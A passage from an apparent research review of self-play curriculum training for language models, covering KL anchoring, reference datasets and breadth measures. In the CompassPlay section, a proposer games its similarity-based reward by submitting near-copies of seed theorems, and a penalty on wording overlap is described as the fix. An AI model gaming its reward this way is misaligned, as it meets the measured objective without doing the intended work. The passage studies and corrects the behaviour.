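Under a KL penalty, the incentive to restore a nearly empty cluster keeps growing as its probability approaches zero, whereas Prism's bonus can multiply a reward by at most six. Suppose most clusters have equal counts and supply questions of ideal difficulty, so that each question earns a reward of 2.84. In one neglected cluster, the best questions reach an agreement of only 0.53, which gives them a difficulty score of 0.45. Even the full bonus raises their reward to only 2.70, so the proposer earns more by leaving that cluster empty.

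Several of these systems do include a true KL penalty, but it pulls the proposer towards the starting model. R-Few gives it a weight of 0.01, Prism includes one in its training objective, and *CompassPlay* keeps the one from the system it builds on. Bailey and colleagues' stated objective for the proposer has none. The starting model is a poor choice for a wide prior because its questions reached only 89 of Mishra's 128 clusters, and 61% of the questions fell in the ten largest clusters. A proposer that stayed identical to the starting model would therefore still be fairly narrow.

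### Staying close to the starting model

A frozen proposer is equivalent to one trained with an infinitely strong KL penalty. In the Lean experiments, it did not drift toward convoluted theorems, but it helped the solver less than the unguided proposer, which did. The solver soon mastered the theorems the frozen proposer could write, and the proposer produced fewer and fewer useful new ones.

*When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum*, a 2026 Stanford course report by Allen and Stäblein, gives small-scale evidence on weaker anchors. They trained two copies of a half-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A program tests every combination to determine exactly which problems are solvable. The proposer's reward was highest when the solver succeeded 40% of the time.

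With a high learning rate and a weak KL penalty, the proposer drifted to problems that the solver almost always got right. With a low learning rate, a KL penalty 20 times as strong and half of the solver's practice drawn from a fixed set, the proposer's problems were too hard. The solver's success rate was about 17% in the steps that had any usable new problems. Allen and Stäblein changed several settings together, so their results don't isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

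A strong anchor also preserves the starting model's weaknesses. A proposer trained directly on about 400,000 example problems used the right format nearly every time, but only about 20% of what it wrote was solvable.

In the strongly anchored run, a programming error rounded the number of solvable new problems down to a multiple of eight, so any step with fewer than eight used none, and the proposer received no reward in 71% of steps. After the repair, the proposer supplied solvable problems throughout, and the solver's success rate on them fluctuated around the 40% target. The solver then got 45.5% of the test problems right on a single attempt, compared with 51.5% before the repair and 54.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the fixed set.

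Solvable problems of about the right difficulty were therefore not enough to beat a fixed set that resembled the test. With 50 test problems and one run per method, the ranking is uncertain. Lost breadth may explain the shortfall, but so may the collapse in success rate and reward partway through the repaired run.

### Does a reference import human limits?

Self-play is appealing partly because it might take a model beyond what people have written down. Critics can object that each of these references brings human data back in, along with its gaps. Prism can't reward a kind of mathematics that the MATH collection lacks, and it gives no credit for combining skills from different clusters. Yu and colleagues found that human examples from one subject tended to help most in that same subject. This helps with steering a model, but it suggests that subjects missing from the examples would stay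 weak. Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's instructions by reading generated theorems and adding rules against the flaws they noticed, so the guide reflects their taste.

*CompassPlay* shows that a proposer can exploit a reference by copying it. In its Lean experiments, the proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reward depended on how closely the new theorem's gradient matched that of the existing proof. Copying the theorem was the easiest way to get a match. By round 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by one minus the overlap in wording reduced the share of near-copies to below 0.5%.

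That correction led to 2,031 proved targets after 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 for a plain difficulty reward, and it reached the latter total with 40% less computation. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than the plain reward. Each method was run only once, so the differences could be due to chance, but the pattern agrees with the Lean runs that had no target in the prompt. Making a new theorem different from the seed seems to help only if the theorem is also relevant to something.

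Defenders of references can reply that a system without one still depends on human data, because its proposer defaults to patterns from pretraining, and these are narrow. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* compares sets of generated requests using the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct meanings a set contains. Across four leading models, requests generated without examples scored at most 12.0. A pool of 175 example instructions scored 20.0, and requests generated with the whole pool as a guide scored 29.1. The comparison between 29.1 and 12.0 is the fairer one, because both generated sets had 1,000 requests. The comparison with the pool somewhat overstates the gain, since a larger set has more room for variety. The same paper warns that a proposer tends to extend whatever structure its examples have, so a badly chosen pool could still narrow the curriculum over many rounds.

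Human-chosen targets don't have to limit a solver to what it could already do, either. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to prove 1,346 of Bailey and colleagues' theorems in 4 million outputs. Self-Guided Self-Play proved almost 10% of those in 8 million outputs and was still proving more. People chose the targets, and the proposer found the intermediate steps. Bailey and colleagues expect harder targets to require a guide that also learns, because the theorems that make good intermediate steps will change as the solver improves.

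Chen and Li propose a measure of breadth that needs no human collection. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two of them if every prover in a given class is nearly as likely to prove one as the other. If the network is well enough connected, and the prover generalises as they assume, the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially. But those theorems might all be increasingly complicated arithmetic, so Chen and Li also ask how many theorems lie within a few links of the ones the prover knows. If two provers each know six theorems, one whose theorems are spread over two regions of the network has more theorems within a few links than one whose theorems are all in the same region.

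For the training distribution, their measure is

1 / Σ [q_τ(x)² / π(x)].

Here q_τ is the distribution over theorems reached by following τ random links from a training theorem, and π is a set of weights that further random steps leave unchanged. If the network is finite and π sums to one, the sum equals one plus the chi-squared divergence of q_τ from π. Maximising the measure is then a true divergence penalty, with π as a wide prior that comes from the network itself. A system can use this penalty only if it can list a theorem's neighbours efficiently, which Chen and Li assume it can. Their improved proposer spreads its choices only among the neighbours of one theorem at a time, so it doesn't guarantee breadth across the whole network.
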